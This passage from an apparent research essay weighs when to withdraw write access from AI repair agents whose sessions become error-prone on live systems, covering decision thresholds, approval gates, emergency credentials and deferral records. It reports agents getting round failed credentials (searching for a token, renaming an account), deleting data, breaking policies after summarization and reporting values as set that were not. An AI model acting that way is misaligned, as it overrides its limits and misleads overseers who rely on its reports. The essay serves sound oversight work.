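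The full system escalates fewer decisions to on-call engineers when they are busy, so that they can concentrate on the unclear cases. It escalated 27.8% of decisions at a load of 0.5 on the paper's scale, but only 2.8% at 0.8. This could be dangerous in a large outage, because engineers are busiest when many things are failing at once, which is also when a repair is most likely to interact with another fault.

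### Undoing failed repairs

STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) relies on reversing bad repairs after they happen. It is a system of AI agents for Kubernetes, which is widely used to run software across many machines. One agent detects faults, another diagnoses them, a third makes repairs and a fourth undoes bad repairs. Only one agent can make changes at a time.

STRATUS measures the severity of a fault as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. The repair agent can then run up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher afterwards, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it reverses them, starting with the latest, and the agent can try something else. In one example, an agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity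 rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and severity returns to 15.

This only works if every change can be undone. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its starting level, but they assume that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. They acknowledge that this is hard to achieve for an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems. The guarantee also covers only what other agents see between repairs, so customers using the service in the illustration would still have experienced the rise to 30. Because severity counts alerts and failures, a repair that deleted last year's invoices without triggering either could pass the check and become permanent.

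The researchers tested STRATUS on two collections of simulated cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The faults included a wrong network port and a service that started the wrong program. All the results below come from tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS, one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
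| STRATUS, retries without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retries with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying from the state left by a failed repair solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Undoing the failed repair before retrying solved another six. The sample is small, at 13 problems, but it suggests that failed repairs can make a system harder to fix. A fresh session would not remove this damage, because it is in the system rather than the agent's history.

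Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the nine problems that STRATUS solved there, the fault disappeared once the agent restarted the affected components, because the fault-injecting program didn't recognise the new ones. Chen and colleagues warn that restarts may not fix persistent faults such as a wrong setting.

The paper reports that STRATUS needed at least one retry on over 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and five or more on over 30%. It averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the best competing agent. On a live system, customers would have to put up with each failed attempt. The paper doesn't report how often repairs made things worse before STRATUS reversed them.

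### What injected faults leave out

Injected faults are useful because the researcher knows the cause and can repeat the test. But real outages often have several interacting causes, and the alarms may be faulty too. Dai and colleagues put each fault in a single service, and Cai and colleagues assumed someone had already supplied an adequate diagnosis. The ITBench restarts also show that an injected fault can have an easy fix when the real fault would not.

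The published rates of harm mostly describe reversible damage, so they can't show how often an agent would do something permanent. Dai and colleagues reset the whole test system after each repair, so a lost table would have no lasting effect. Their measure of success is whether service recovers within 60 seconds, and GuardedAct's measure of harm is based on slow responses and errors. Neither measure would detect a missing day of orders if the application kept running. In these tests, no customer receives a wrong email or pays twice.

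Bilal and colleagues rank tests on a five-step scale, from written questions to small trials on a live service with approval, monitoring and automatic rollback. The tests of GuardedAct, STRATUS and the Train Ticket system used running clusters but no real customers, so they fall around the fourth step. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, also finds that most evidence for letting agents reverse their own actions comes from code repositories and test systems.

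None of the three experiments compared the same agent in an error-prone session and a fresh one. They measured rates of harm in short trials, most of which ended within minutes, but an agent that has misread a fault for an hour might choose riskier repairs or misjudge more of them.

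## The argument for withdrawing write access, and its objections

When a session becomes error-prone, a company can take away its write access but still let it read the system and propose changes. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. An error-prone session is more likely than a healthy one to make a wrong change.
2. A wrong change to a live system can cost far more than a right one gains.
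3. The company can't rely on the agent to notice that something has gone wrong.
4. A safer decision-maker, such as a fresh session or an engineer, can take over without too much delay.

If all four hold, the session should hand its changes over. The evidence is strongest for the third premise and weakest for the fourth.

### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is partly true by definition, but evidence is needed on the size of the increase and on whether it extends to changes on live systems. The jump in TRAVERSE from 3.0% to 40.4% after a wrong step is large, but task difficulty explains an unknown part of it. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled imitation of earlier errors. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

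The clearest causal evidence concerns rules that are lost when an agent's history is summarized. In *Governance Decay*, seven models never broke a written policy while it was in their history, but they broke it in 30% of runs after one summary. One model, GLM, broke the policy 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the researchers restored it to the same summary. In the 100 runs of the email test in *Lost in Context Compaction*, no session deleted an email before the summary, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the user's instruction to wait.

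Real coding sessions give weaker support. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that agents broke 7 of the 24 rules that summaries had dropped and that later came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 rules that the summaries had kept (19%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The harness can also restore a forgotten rule, which is less disruptive than withdrawing write access.

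The second premise is true of some changes and false of others. Dai and colleagues start from the claim that a wrong repair often costs more than no repair, but they measured failed repairs and recovery times rather than money. The premise holds in the DataTalks.Club case, where a correct clean-up would have removed some duplicate resources and the wrong one removed years of course data. It doesn't hold for restarting a stateless web server, because a needless restart does little harm and a well-chosen one may end an outage.

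Several studies support the third premise. In 32 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, evidence against the error was already available when the error first appeared. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports an audit of 100 failed runs by twelve models, 72 of which failed because the agent mishandled evidence about what the task really required. In 21 runs, a test the agent had run showed that its work violated a requirement, but none of its four submissions fixed the problem.

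Newer models have the same weakness. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features. Each agent built a feature in stages within one session, adding to its own earlier code, and was not told whether a stage had passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Live systems have alarms that would expose some of these errors, so the figure is probably too high for visible outages, but it may be about right for wrong settings that trigger no alarm.

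### Who would decide instead

As Samani and Atkeson point out, a system can rely less on a language model only if it has something else to rely on. A fresh session is the quickest replacement, but it starts with the system the old session changed and depends on whatever account of those changes it receives.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how the account of an agent's error affects a model that takes over its work. They paused each agent partway through a task, such as filling in a weekly plan, after it had saved a wrong value, and had a different model continue. With a truthful note that described the error and gave the right value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers edited the history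 so that the old agent seemed to have saved the right value, although the system still held the wrong one. The new model then got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited history.

A second test used everyday apps with a shared database. When a write to the database had not taken effect, the new model completed 45% of tasks if the record showed a failure and 28% if it wrongly showed success.

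A harness that writes its handoff note from the old session's history could easily make this mistake. Before the experiment, agents said they were finished in 1,074 of 1,350 ordinary runs on the planning tasks. In 393 of those, the system held a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully set. The harness therefore needs to check the system's state before describing it to a new session.

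Even a truthful note can carry over a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, and the restored agent would have followed it again. A fresh session that plans from the original request might avoid some of these failures. The best direct evidence for restarting is Lee's fairly small gain of 8.8 percentage points on test tasks.

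An engineer can question the plan, but nobody has measured how often engineers wrongly approve or reject an agent's repairs under real outage conditions. Dai and colleagues assume that handing a decision to a person is reliable. Even so, it mattered in their tests which decisions were handed over. One method without a safety limit sent 49.5% of decisions to a person and had a false remediation rate of 13.8%, while their full system sent fewer decisions and had a lower false remediation rate.

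### When waiting is worth the cost

Let q be the chance that the session's change is wrong, and r the chance that the replacement's change is wrong. A right change brings a benefit B and a wrong one causes a loss L, both measured against leaving the system alone. Waiting for the replacement costs w, which includes any harm that continues in the meantime. The expected value of each choice is:

Acting now: (1 − q) × B − q × L = B − q × (B + L)

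Waiting: B − r × (B + L) − w

Waiting is therefore better when:

w < (q − r) × (B + L)

Samani and Atkeson describe a similar rule in words. Under it, a decision goes to a person when the expected improvement outweighs the cost and delay of the transfer.

Suppose q is 0.40 and r is 0.03. If B + L is $50,000, waiting is worthwhile when it costs less than $18,500. If B + L is $500, the threshold is $185. When each minute of delay costs $1,000, waiting is worthwhile for up to 18.5 minutes in the first case and about 11 seconds in the second.

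The two rates are only an illustration. They come from Rahman and colleagues' step labels for software engineering, which cover test runs rather than changes to live systems. An engineer or a fresh session facing the same hard fault could be wrong much more often than 3% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a much smaller gap in models' written reasoning, where 8.9% of steps were wrong after an error and 3.1% were wrong after a correct step.

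False alarms also shrink the gap. With the hypothetical monitor described earlier, 47% of flagged sessions were actually error-prone. If those sessions have a 40% chance of making a wrong change and the rest have a 3% chance, the average for a flagged session is about 20%.

| Assumed chances of a wrong change | Threshold if B + L is $50,000 | Threshold if B + L is $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% now, 3% after waiting | $18,500 | $185 |
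| About 20% now (47% of alarms right), 3% after waiting | $8,700 | $87 |
| 8.9% now, 3.1% after waiting | $2,900 | $29 |

The threshold depends on the sum of B and L, so waiting can be better than acting now even when a wrong change costs no more than a right one gains. The imbalance in the second premise matters when doing nothing is also an option. If B is $10,000, L is $40,000 and q is 0.40, acting now has an expected value of −$10,000, which is worse than doing nothing. Waiting has an expected value of $8,500 minus its cost, so doing nothing is the best option if waiting costs more than $8,500.

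The rule depends on the difference between q and r, so a session's condition matters only when it changes that difference enough to change the decision. Suppose an engineer is wrong 1% of the time, a healthy session 3% and an error-prone one 40%, with $50,000 at stake. Asking the engineer is worth up to $1,000 for a healthy session and up to $19,500 for an error-prone one. The company should therefore always ask if asking costs $200 and never ask if asking costs $30,000. The decision should depend on how the session is going only if asking costs between $1,000 and $19,500.

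If healthy sessions were also wrong 40% of the time, both thresholds would be $19,500. Any wait worthwhile for an error-prone session would then be worthwhile for every session, so the limit should always apply. Switching to a fresh session wouldn't help, because it would be just as likely to get the change wrong.

### Standing limits and better models

Some people would object that good standing limits make session-based ones redundant. A standing limit could have prevented all five reported incidents, and it needs no monitor. It also covers mistakes made before a session shows any sign of trouble. In the coding sessions studied in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, for example, most of Claude Opus 4.6's rule violations happened before the first summary.

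The objection is right about any action that the agent doesn't need or that can be delayed with little harm. A company should simply forbid a repair agent to delete databases. But it can't forbid the agent to restart services, and asking an engineer about every restart could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. Changes like these fall between the two thresholds, where a session-based limit can help. Samani and Atkeson note that an independently verified safeguard can stay in place while a system adjusts how far it relies on a model, so a company can use both kinds of limit.

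Better models are another reason for doubt, since they might soon make a limit designed for today's agents a nuisance. In FeatureArc, the strongest agent, built on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of whole features. That drop is weak evidence that the agent did worse in later stages, because an agent with an independent 83.6% chance of passing each stage would complete about 52% of features of the average length, 3.6 stages.

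A better comparison is between stages. Across all ten agents, new functions worked 70.2% of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 22.6% when it had failed. Harder features must explain part of the gap, but much of it also seems to come from earlier faulty code, because 72.9% of the later failures involved a defect from an earlier stage. A fresh session would inherit the same code, so these results support checking the work between stages more than replacing the session.

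Models could improve enough to weaken the first premise. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering, for instance, did not imitate earlier errors in the running-sum test. If q fell to 0.04 and r to 0.003, the threshold for a $50,000 change would fall from $18,500 to $1,850. Companies would probably give better agents more important work, which would raise the threshold again. The practical answer is to measure q and r again with each new model and remove the limit if the gap disappears.

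### Self-correction and workarounds

Withdrawing write access may stop an agent just as it is about to fix its own mistake. Agents fix many of their mistakes, as the ReInBench figures showed. An interruption can also leave a change half finished, which may be worse than finishing or reversing it.

An agent without write access can still read the system, find the mistake and propose a fix. Reading also gives it outside evidence, which it probably needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. It cites a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7%. These were older models, and the strongest made far fewer errors to begin with, so its errors may have been harder to correct.

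There is also some evidence that returning to an earlier state can work better than pressing on. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves matching copies of an agent's history and its working environment. After a failure, the agent can return both to an earlier point and try again, with information about what went wrong. Agents completed more tasks this way than with the comparison methods. However, the system must control the environment, and a live service with real customers can't be rewound as cleanly.

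More troublingly, a limit could push the agent to find another route. The PocketOS agent looked for a token when its credentials failed, and the agent that couldn't find Alex Turner renamed its own account. An agent that has lost its write access could respond the same way and do more damage than the change it was blocked from making would have done. The limit therefore has to cover every credential the session can reach. It should also leave the agent a permitted way to make progress, such as sending its proposal to an engineer.

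Users may also bypass the restriction. An impatient engineer could paste the agent's command into a terminal without checking it, or open a new session and give it the old plan. If the engineer pastes the command, r equals q because the same change goes ahead unchecked, and the restriction causes a delay with no benefit. The same is true if an engineer approves every request. How often people would do this is unknown, but it would be more likely if most alarms were false.

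### How other occupations treat tired workers

One objection is that this treats agents more strictly than tired engineers, who also make mistakes but don't usually lose their access. However, some safety-critical occupations do take tired people off the job, and the rules for American nuclear power plants closely resemble a session-based limit.

Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, if a worker declares that they are too tired to work safely, the plant must immediately stop them from performing safety-related duties. If other rules require someone to keep doing those duties, the worker continues, but the plant must immediately act to relieve them. The plant can give the worker other duties only if an assessment finds them fit for those duties. An agent that loses write access but can still read and propose changes is in a similar position to a reassigned worker, although nobody would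 first have assessed whether it was fit for its remaining tasks.

The plants also have standing limits. An NRC guide lists fixed controls on working hours alongside the rules on declaring and assessing fatigue. *Waivers and exceptions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), allows a plant to waive some of the limits on hours if a shift manager finds this necessary to prevent or reduce a danger. In an NRC example, the plant has enough staff once a second officer is present, so the waiver no longer applies and the first officer has to go home. This matches the fourth premise, since a tired worker stays only while nobody better placed is there to take over.

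The plants also have checks that don't depend on workers reporting themselves. eCFR lists assessments that follow an incident or an observed reason for concern, and requires plants to document the results. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) adds a follow-up assessment for workers who return after a break of less than ten hours. Such outside checks matter even more for agents, which rarely notice their own errors.

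Research on hospital doctors gives some idea of whether limits like these work. *Safe limits on work hours for the nursing profession*, a review, cites a randomised trial in which junior doctors on traditional schedules with very long shifts made serious errors 35.9% more often than a group without those shifts. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* found that junior doctors had 7.8 times the odds of reporting a significant error caused by fatigue in months with five to nine long shifts, compared with months without any. The trial is more reliable, because the doctors in the second study reported their own errors and judged the cause themselves.

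However, shorter hours haven't always helped patients. *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?* notes that some studies found more complications or errors after hospitals restricted doctors' hours, some found no change and others found fewer. One plausible reason for the bad results is that the replacement doctor knew less about the patient, which would mean a higher r in the decision rule. A fresh session with a poor handoff note has the same problem.

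The comparison is also imperfect. A tired worker recovers after sleep, whereas an agent's session doesn't improve by waiting, though a new one can start within seconds. Fatigue also builds fairly predictably with hours worked, but session length predicted ordinary mistakes poorly in TRAVERSE.

### The same command from two sessions

Suppose two sessions are working on identical copies of a shop's website. Both propose the same correct command, which would return the payment service to yesterday's release. One session proposes it after 20 steps without an error, and the other after six failed repairs. Should an approval gate treat them differently?

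A gate usually has to decide without confirmation that a command is correct, so the session's history is evidence about whether the command is likely to be right. Similarly, a doctor's 26th hour on duty is a reason to double-check a prescription, even though it may be fine. If the command were confirmed to be correct, the gate should approve it immediately regardless of the session's earlier failures, because the command does the same thing whichever session sends it and a delay would only prolong the outage.

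How much the session's history should count depends on how well the gate can check the command itself. Suppose 3% of commands from the clean session are wrong, compared with 40% from the troubled one, and an automatic check passes 95% of right commands and 10% of wrong ones. A command that passes then has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong if it came from the clean session, and about 6.6% if it came from the troubled one. With $50,000 at stake, it would still be worth up to about $2,800 to have an engineer with a 1% error rate decide on the troubled session's command. It would be worth nothing for the clean session's command, because the engineer is more likely to be wrong than the command is.

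A better check makes a session's history less important. If the check passed only 0.1% of wrong commands, the troubled session's command would have a 0.07% chance of being wrong, and the gate could reasonably approve both. Samani and Atkeson describe a validator that approves a plan for moving blocks only if the plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal. Such a validator doesn't require data on how often the planner has failed.

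The gate should also check the system's current state. In a real incident, six failed repairs may have changed the database since yesterday, so the release that would have worked in the first session could fail in the second.

Approving one command is also different from restoring write access. The gate can inspect the rollback that the troubled session proposes, but write access would also cover every later command, which nobody has seen yet. The session's history may be the best evidence for judging those commands. A company can therefore approve the rollback and still require the session to ask before its next change.

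## Separating emergency fixes from changes that can wait

An agent without write access can still propose changes. Most proposals can wait until someone has checked them, but a few can't because customers would lose money or data in the meantime. Companies already have rules for engineers deciding whether a change can wait, and the same rules are a reasonable starting point for agents.

### How companies handle urgent changes

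ITIL (2011), a widely used set of guidelines for running IT services, defines an emergency change as one that can't wait for the usual schedule, such as a security patch or a fix for a major incident. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide to the later ITIL 4, also describes standard and normal changes.

| Category | Example | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Adding a server when traffic rises | The company, once and in advance |
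| Normal | Changing a database's schema | A designated person or group, for each change |
| Emergency | Blocking an attack in progress | A small group that can meet at short notice |

AWS's *Change and release management* describes a standard change as having a defined trigger, proven and documented steps, and usually a low risk. The trigger matters for agents because, for example, a company's approval to restart a web server whenever it stops responding doesn't cover an agent restarting it on a hunch.

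Some exemptions for automation also assume that the software always does the same thing. AWS's *Change Enablement in the Cloud* (2024) advises that a server needs no change ticket if no person triggers its deployment, such as when a group of servers replaces a failed one from a fixed image. An agent can also deploy a server without a person triggering it, but the agent chooses what to deploy and why, so the exemption shouldn't apply.

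Isambard, a British supercomputing service, tells its staff that an emergency change has the same requirements as a normal one, and that only the speed and method of communication differ. The people deciding on the change still ask how long it will take and what else is scheduled for the same time. If possible, they also want a test plan and a plan for undoing the change.

Some checks on an emergency fix can wait until after it is made. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets rules for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. A provider normally has to announce a major change, such as moving large amounts of government data to another data centre, at least 30 business days ahead. In an emergency it can make the change first, but it must then notify everyone concerned, supply the usual documents and complete the assessment. FedRAMP can require a provider under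 a formal corrective action plan to get approval in advance. This resembles restricting an error-prone session, although it applies to a whole company.

CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the section on changes from a catalogue of security controls by NIST, the US standards agency. Organisations should decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change, and record the decision. An optional addition restricts changes in circumstances the organisation defines, which could include a change freeze. Ilmo's *My notes on the SRE book* mentions such a freeze at Google, which can stop releases for the rest of a quarter once a service has used up its "error budget", the amount of failure the company has agreed to tolerate.

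A freeze needs an exception for emergencies. A retailer that freezes changes during a sale, for example, would still need to fix an outage in its online shop. The exception should cover only changes that stop the harm, so an agent might switch off a broken feature but shouldn't install an improved version.

### Stopping the harm before repairing the cause

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE), advises engineers facing a major outage to get the system working as well as it can before they look for the cause. They might send traffic away from a broken group of servers, turn off some features to reduce the load, or drop traffic altogether to keep the failure from spreading. The chapter compares this to how pilots are taught to keep flying the plane first and troubleshoot second. If a bug may be destroying data permanently, the best response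 may be to freeze the system, even though this makes the outage worse for a while.

An error-prone session is more likely to misdiagnose a problem, so mitigations suit it better than repairs, which depend more on the diagnosis. For example, turning off a broken recommendation feature can relieve an overloaded online shop whether the cause is a bad release or a slow database. Repairing the database helps only if the database is at fault.

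A mitigation can also allow enough time for a better decision. An O'Reilly article argues that nobody needs to wake an expert at 2 a.m. if a standard mitigation will hold until morning. It adds that mitigations fail when teams don't practise them, as with backups that nobody has tried to restore. A rollback command that an agent has never run is unreliable for the same reason.

Mitigations can destroy evidence. For example, a restart clears the server's memory, so the harness should first save the logs and a record of the server's state if that takes only seconds.

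### A test for emergencies

These practices suggest a test for any change that an error-prone session proposes. The change can go ahead without waiting for a person or a fresh session if all four conditions hold:

1. Harm is occurring, or will begin at a known time.
2. The action would reduce the harm.
3. The action is narrow and reversible.
4. No safer decision-maker can act in time.

The harness can check the first condition against a service-level objective, which is a target such as "99.9% of payments succeed each month". Zhao and colleagues define an incident as a period in which a service violates or credibly threatens such an objective. Over 30 days, a 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of complete failure, so a payment service that has been down for ten minutes has used almost a quarter of that time.

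The second condition is harder because it depends partly on the diagnosis. A company can reduce this dependence by preparing a list that matches symptoms with mitigations, such as restarting a stateless server that has stopped responding to health checks. The agent then picks from the list instead of inventing a remedy. A fixed menu like this reduced harm by itself in the GuardedAct experiment.

The third condition excludes some of Google's emergency options. Moving all traffic to another data centre, for example, is a reversible change but a wide one. A company can still prepare this mitigation, with an automatic check for spare capacity, but an engineer or a healthy session should start it.

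"In time" in the fourth condition means before waiting becomes riskier than letting the session act. The harness should try a fresh session first, though this may not help if the system's state is unclear or the task itself is difficult.

### Who declares the emergency

An agent in an error-prone session shouldn't decide whether the conditions hold, because it may be wrong that there is an emergency. For instance, it might have mistaken an alarm from a test server for one from production. An agent may also look for a way past an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did, and declaring an emergency would be an easy way past the restriction if it restored write access.

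An alarm tied to a service-level objective can declare an emergency without relying on the agent's judgment. For example, a company could set its monitoring program to declare one when more than 5% of payments fail for three minutes. The on-call engineer can also declare one, which covers harm that the monitors don't measure, such as invoices with the wrong tax.

The session should still be able to report a suspected emergency. Its report would alert the engineer and perhaps start a fresh session to investigate, but wouldn't restore any access. A mistaken report would take up a few minutes of someone's time.

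Even when an alarm is correct, the session may have caused the problem. Google advises engineers to look at what changed most recently, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it. If payments start failing two minutes after the session edited a network setting, the harness should first consider reversing that edit. Otherwise, a session could cause an outage and then receive emergency permissions because of it.

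### One outage and two proposed changes

Suppose a shop loses $200 a minute while its checkout is down, and an engineer is 15 minutes away, so waiting would cost $3,000. An agent in an error-prone session proposes restarting a stateless checkout server and repairing the database's schema.

Under the decision rule given earlier, waiting is better if it costs less than the amount at stake multiplied by the gap between the two error rates. The amount at stake is how much worse off a wrong change would leave the shop than a right one. It excludes losses during the 15 minutes, which the cost of waiting already covers. With the same illustrative error rates of 40% for the session and 3% for the engineer, the gap is 0.37.

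| Proposed change | Amount at stake | Threshold | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | $2,000 | $740 | $3,000 | Go ahead |
| Repair the schema | $50,000 | $18,500 | $3,000 | Wait |

This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of acting now, because a wrong restart wouldn't end the outage and the shop would still lose the $3,000 while it waited for the engineer. The restart has a 60% chance of being right, so it saves $1,800 on average. That is still above the $740 threshold, so the restart should go ahead. With this correction, the session should act immediately only if less than about $4,900 is at stake, compared with $8,100 under the simple rule.

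Whether the restart should wait also depends on how soon the engineer can act. If the engineer could act in two minutes, waiting would cost only $400, and the restart should wait as well.

In a much worse outage that lost the shop $2,000 a minute, waiting would cost $30,000, so the simple rule would justify making the schema repair now. Under the corrected version, the saving of $18,000 falls just short of the $18,500 threshold, so the repair should wait. Nobody can estimate these amounts that precisely during an outage, so the test separately requires that a change be reversible, however large the outage. A mitigation may also avoid the dilemma. If the shop could accept orders and charge for them later, the loss might fall from $2,000 a minute to $100, and waiting would cost $1,500.

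### Emergency access

An engineer who needs to act quickly may use an emergency account with more permissions than their usual one. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes a control for managing temporary and emergency accounts automatically. Another control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change*, allows only qualified and authorised people to start changes. grokify's *CM*, another copy of the catalogue, explains that organisations log access used for changes so that they can respond if they later discover an unauthorised change.

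An agent's emergency access can be much narrower than a person's. An engineer may need broad powers because faults can be unpredictable, but an agent can hand an unpredictable fault to the engineer. The harness could issue a credential that permits one restart of one server and expires after five minutes. It should keep the credential out of any file the agent can read and store the log where the agent can't edit it.

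Someone should review each use of emergency access soon afterwards, perhaps on the next working day, to check whether the emergency was real, whether the action helped and whether the access has ended. If most emergencies turn out to be false, the trigger needs to change.

Emergency access for an error-prone session should exclude all irreversible actions, such as deleting a table, because a later review can't undo them, however good the log is.

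### How to defer a change

A change that fails the test is deferred. The agent writes it up as a ticket or, if it involves code, as a pull request, which is a proposed edit that someone else reviews before it takes effect. Bilal and colleagues treat proposing and executing as separate permissions, so an agent can draft a change that it can't apply.

The record has to give the next decision-maker enough information to judge the change without trusting the session. For the schema repair, it might look like this:

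| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Checkout has failed since the 14:00 release, with errors about a missing address column |
| Proposed change | Restore the column and refill it from the new address table |
| Evidence | The error log, and a list of the table's columns at 14:12 |
| Rollback plan | Pause new orders, copy both tables, and restore the copies if the repair fails |
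| Owner | The engineer on call for payments |
| Expiry | 18:00 today |

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent separate facts, each with a source and time, from inferences, each with its uncertainty. In the example, the missing column is a fact, but the idea that restoring it will fix checkout is an inference. The harness should attach the original query results, because the session's summary of them may be wrong.

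FedRAMP's notices must also include a summary of the effect on customers, a plan for verifying the change, and the name of the person who approved it. These would be useful additions for a change as risky as the schema repair.

The system may have changed by the time someone approves the proposal. Another engineer might have restored the column at 14:20, and refilling it could overwrite new addresses. The harness should repeat the queries immediately before the change and stop if the results differ in any way that matters. AWS's CloudFormation, which creates cloud resources from written descriptions, can preview whether a change would delete or replace anything critical, and the harness should also run that preview just before the change.

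The expiry date prevents someone from applying an old proposal to a system it no longer fits. But the fault may still exist at 18:00, so expiry should alert the owner, who then closes the proposal or asks for a new investigation. ITIL practice is to keep a record of every request for change, even a rejected one. These records also let an agent in a later session see that an engineer has already rejected the same idea.

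### Deadlines that are hours away

A nearly full disk deserves attention even though it does no harm until the database can no longer save orders. ITIL similarly classifies the failure of one disk in a mirrored pair as an incident, even though customers haven't noticed it.

Whether a filling disk is an emergency depends on how quickly it is filling. With 40 GB free and 4 GB of new data an hour, the company has ten hours before the disk is full, so the agent should defer. At 80 GB an hour, the company has 30 minutes, and the agent may have to act if nobody else can.

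It should then pause the job that is writing the data, if that is safe, or enlarge the disk. Cloud disks can be hard to shrink, but enlarging one loses no data and costs only money. Deleting files is much riskier, as the TRAVERSE agent showed when it cleared a full disk.

A website's certificate proves its identity to browsers, which warn visitors away once the certificate expires. The expiry time is an exact deadline. If an agent finds at 6 p.m. that a certificate expires at midnight, it has six hours to find someone, so the fourth condition is not met.

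The harness could handle the certificate renewal without relying on the session's judgment. It could alert the on-call engineer at once and again at 9 p.m. If nobody had responded by 11 p.m., it could run a renewal procedure that the team had already tested, keeping the old certificate in case the new one didn't work.

### A vulnerability under attack

The University of Edinburgh's examples of emergency changes include patching after a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that had no fix at the time. FedRAMP counts ordinary patching as routine. The same patch can therefore belong to either category, depending largely on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

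Waiting during an attack can do permanent harm because a company can't retrieve stolen data. Speed therefore matters more than in an ordinary outage, but a patch can still break other software, and an error-prone session may install the wrong version or patch the wrong server. If the company has prepared the mitigation, the session can instead block access to the vulnerable page. Customers would lose one feature while an engineer or a fresh session tested the patch.

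An alarm about an attack should come from a security system outside the session. Otherwise, an attacker who can plant text in the logs could fake one and persuade the agent to shut down a healthy service. A real attack may also have caused the session's errors, in which case the session shouldn't be used in the response.

### Stopping halfway through a change

Withdrawing write access in the middle of a change can be worse than letting the session finish. Suppose an agent is moving ten million customer records into a new table and has moved six million when its session becomes error-prone. If the website still reads only the old table, the move can stop without affecting customers. If the website has already switched to the new table, stopping the move leaves the other four million customers unable to log in.

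The best protection is to plan the stopping points before the move begins. The agent could move the records in batches of 10,000, each in a database transaction, so that either all of a batch's changes take effect or none do. The old table would remain complete and up to date until the move was finished. If the session became error-prone during a batch, the harness would let that batch finish or cancel it, then stop the move. At most 10,000 records would be waiting for a decision, and customers could still log in through the old table.

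It also helps if the agent writes a program to move the records instead of moving them itself. An engineer can test and approve the program before it runs. Because the program makes no new decisions, it can then continue safely even if the agent loses its access.

Some changes have no safe stopping point. Before a long change starts, the harness should prompt the agent to name a point where it could safely stop. If the agent can't, an engineer should supervise from the beginning. An agent in an error-prone session shouldn't start such a change.

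Stopping immediately is still right when the change itself is causing the damage. If the program is writing the wrong customer's address into each record, finishing the batch creates thousands more errors. Google's advice to freeze a system that is corrupting data applies here, even if freezing it takes the website offline.

If the session loses its access halfway through a change and nobody has planned for it, the harness should call an engineer and list exactly which steps finished. It might also block new changes to the affected records in the meantime. The session's plan may be what went wrong, so having that plan is not a good enough reason to let the session continue.

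### An agent that wants to undo its own mistake

An agent that has just broken something may be wrong about what it did, so it may be less able to fix the problem than it seems. In Pakhomov's experiments, agents often listed a value as set when the system held a different one. The DataTalks.Club deletion was an attempt to clean up after an earlier mistake.

Undoing a change during an error-prone session is safer if the agent prepared the reversal before making the change. Suppose the agent lowered a timeout from 30 seconds to 5, and the harness saved the old value first. If customers start seeing errors, the harness can confirm that the timeout is still 5 seconds and restore it to 30. The agent doesn't need to diagnose anything or write a new command, so it hardly matters that its session is error-prone.

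If the agent has deleted 400 orders, recreating them from memory would be a new change. Some of the recreated orders may be wrong, and writing them could overwrite data that an engineer might have recovered. The agent should report the deletion immediately, stop, and leave the recovery to someone else.

Even a prepared reversal can go wrong if other people have changed the system since. If an engineer has raised the timeout to 60 seconds, restoring it to 30 would undo that change, so the harness should stop and ask. When the harness has several changes to reverse, it should normally start with the latest, because later changes may depend on earlier ones. Google recommends documenting test changes carefully so that engineers can return the system to its original setup, and a harness can keep that record automatically.

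A successful undo repairs the system but doesn't change the session's history. The agent may still rely on the assumption that led to the mistake, so the undo alone isn't enough reason to restore its write access.

### The costs of deferral

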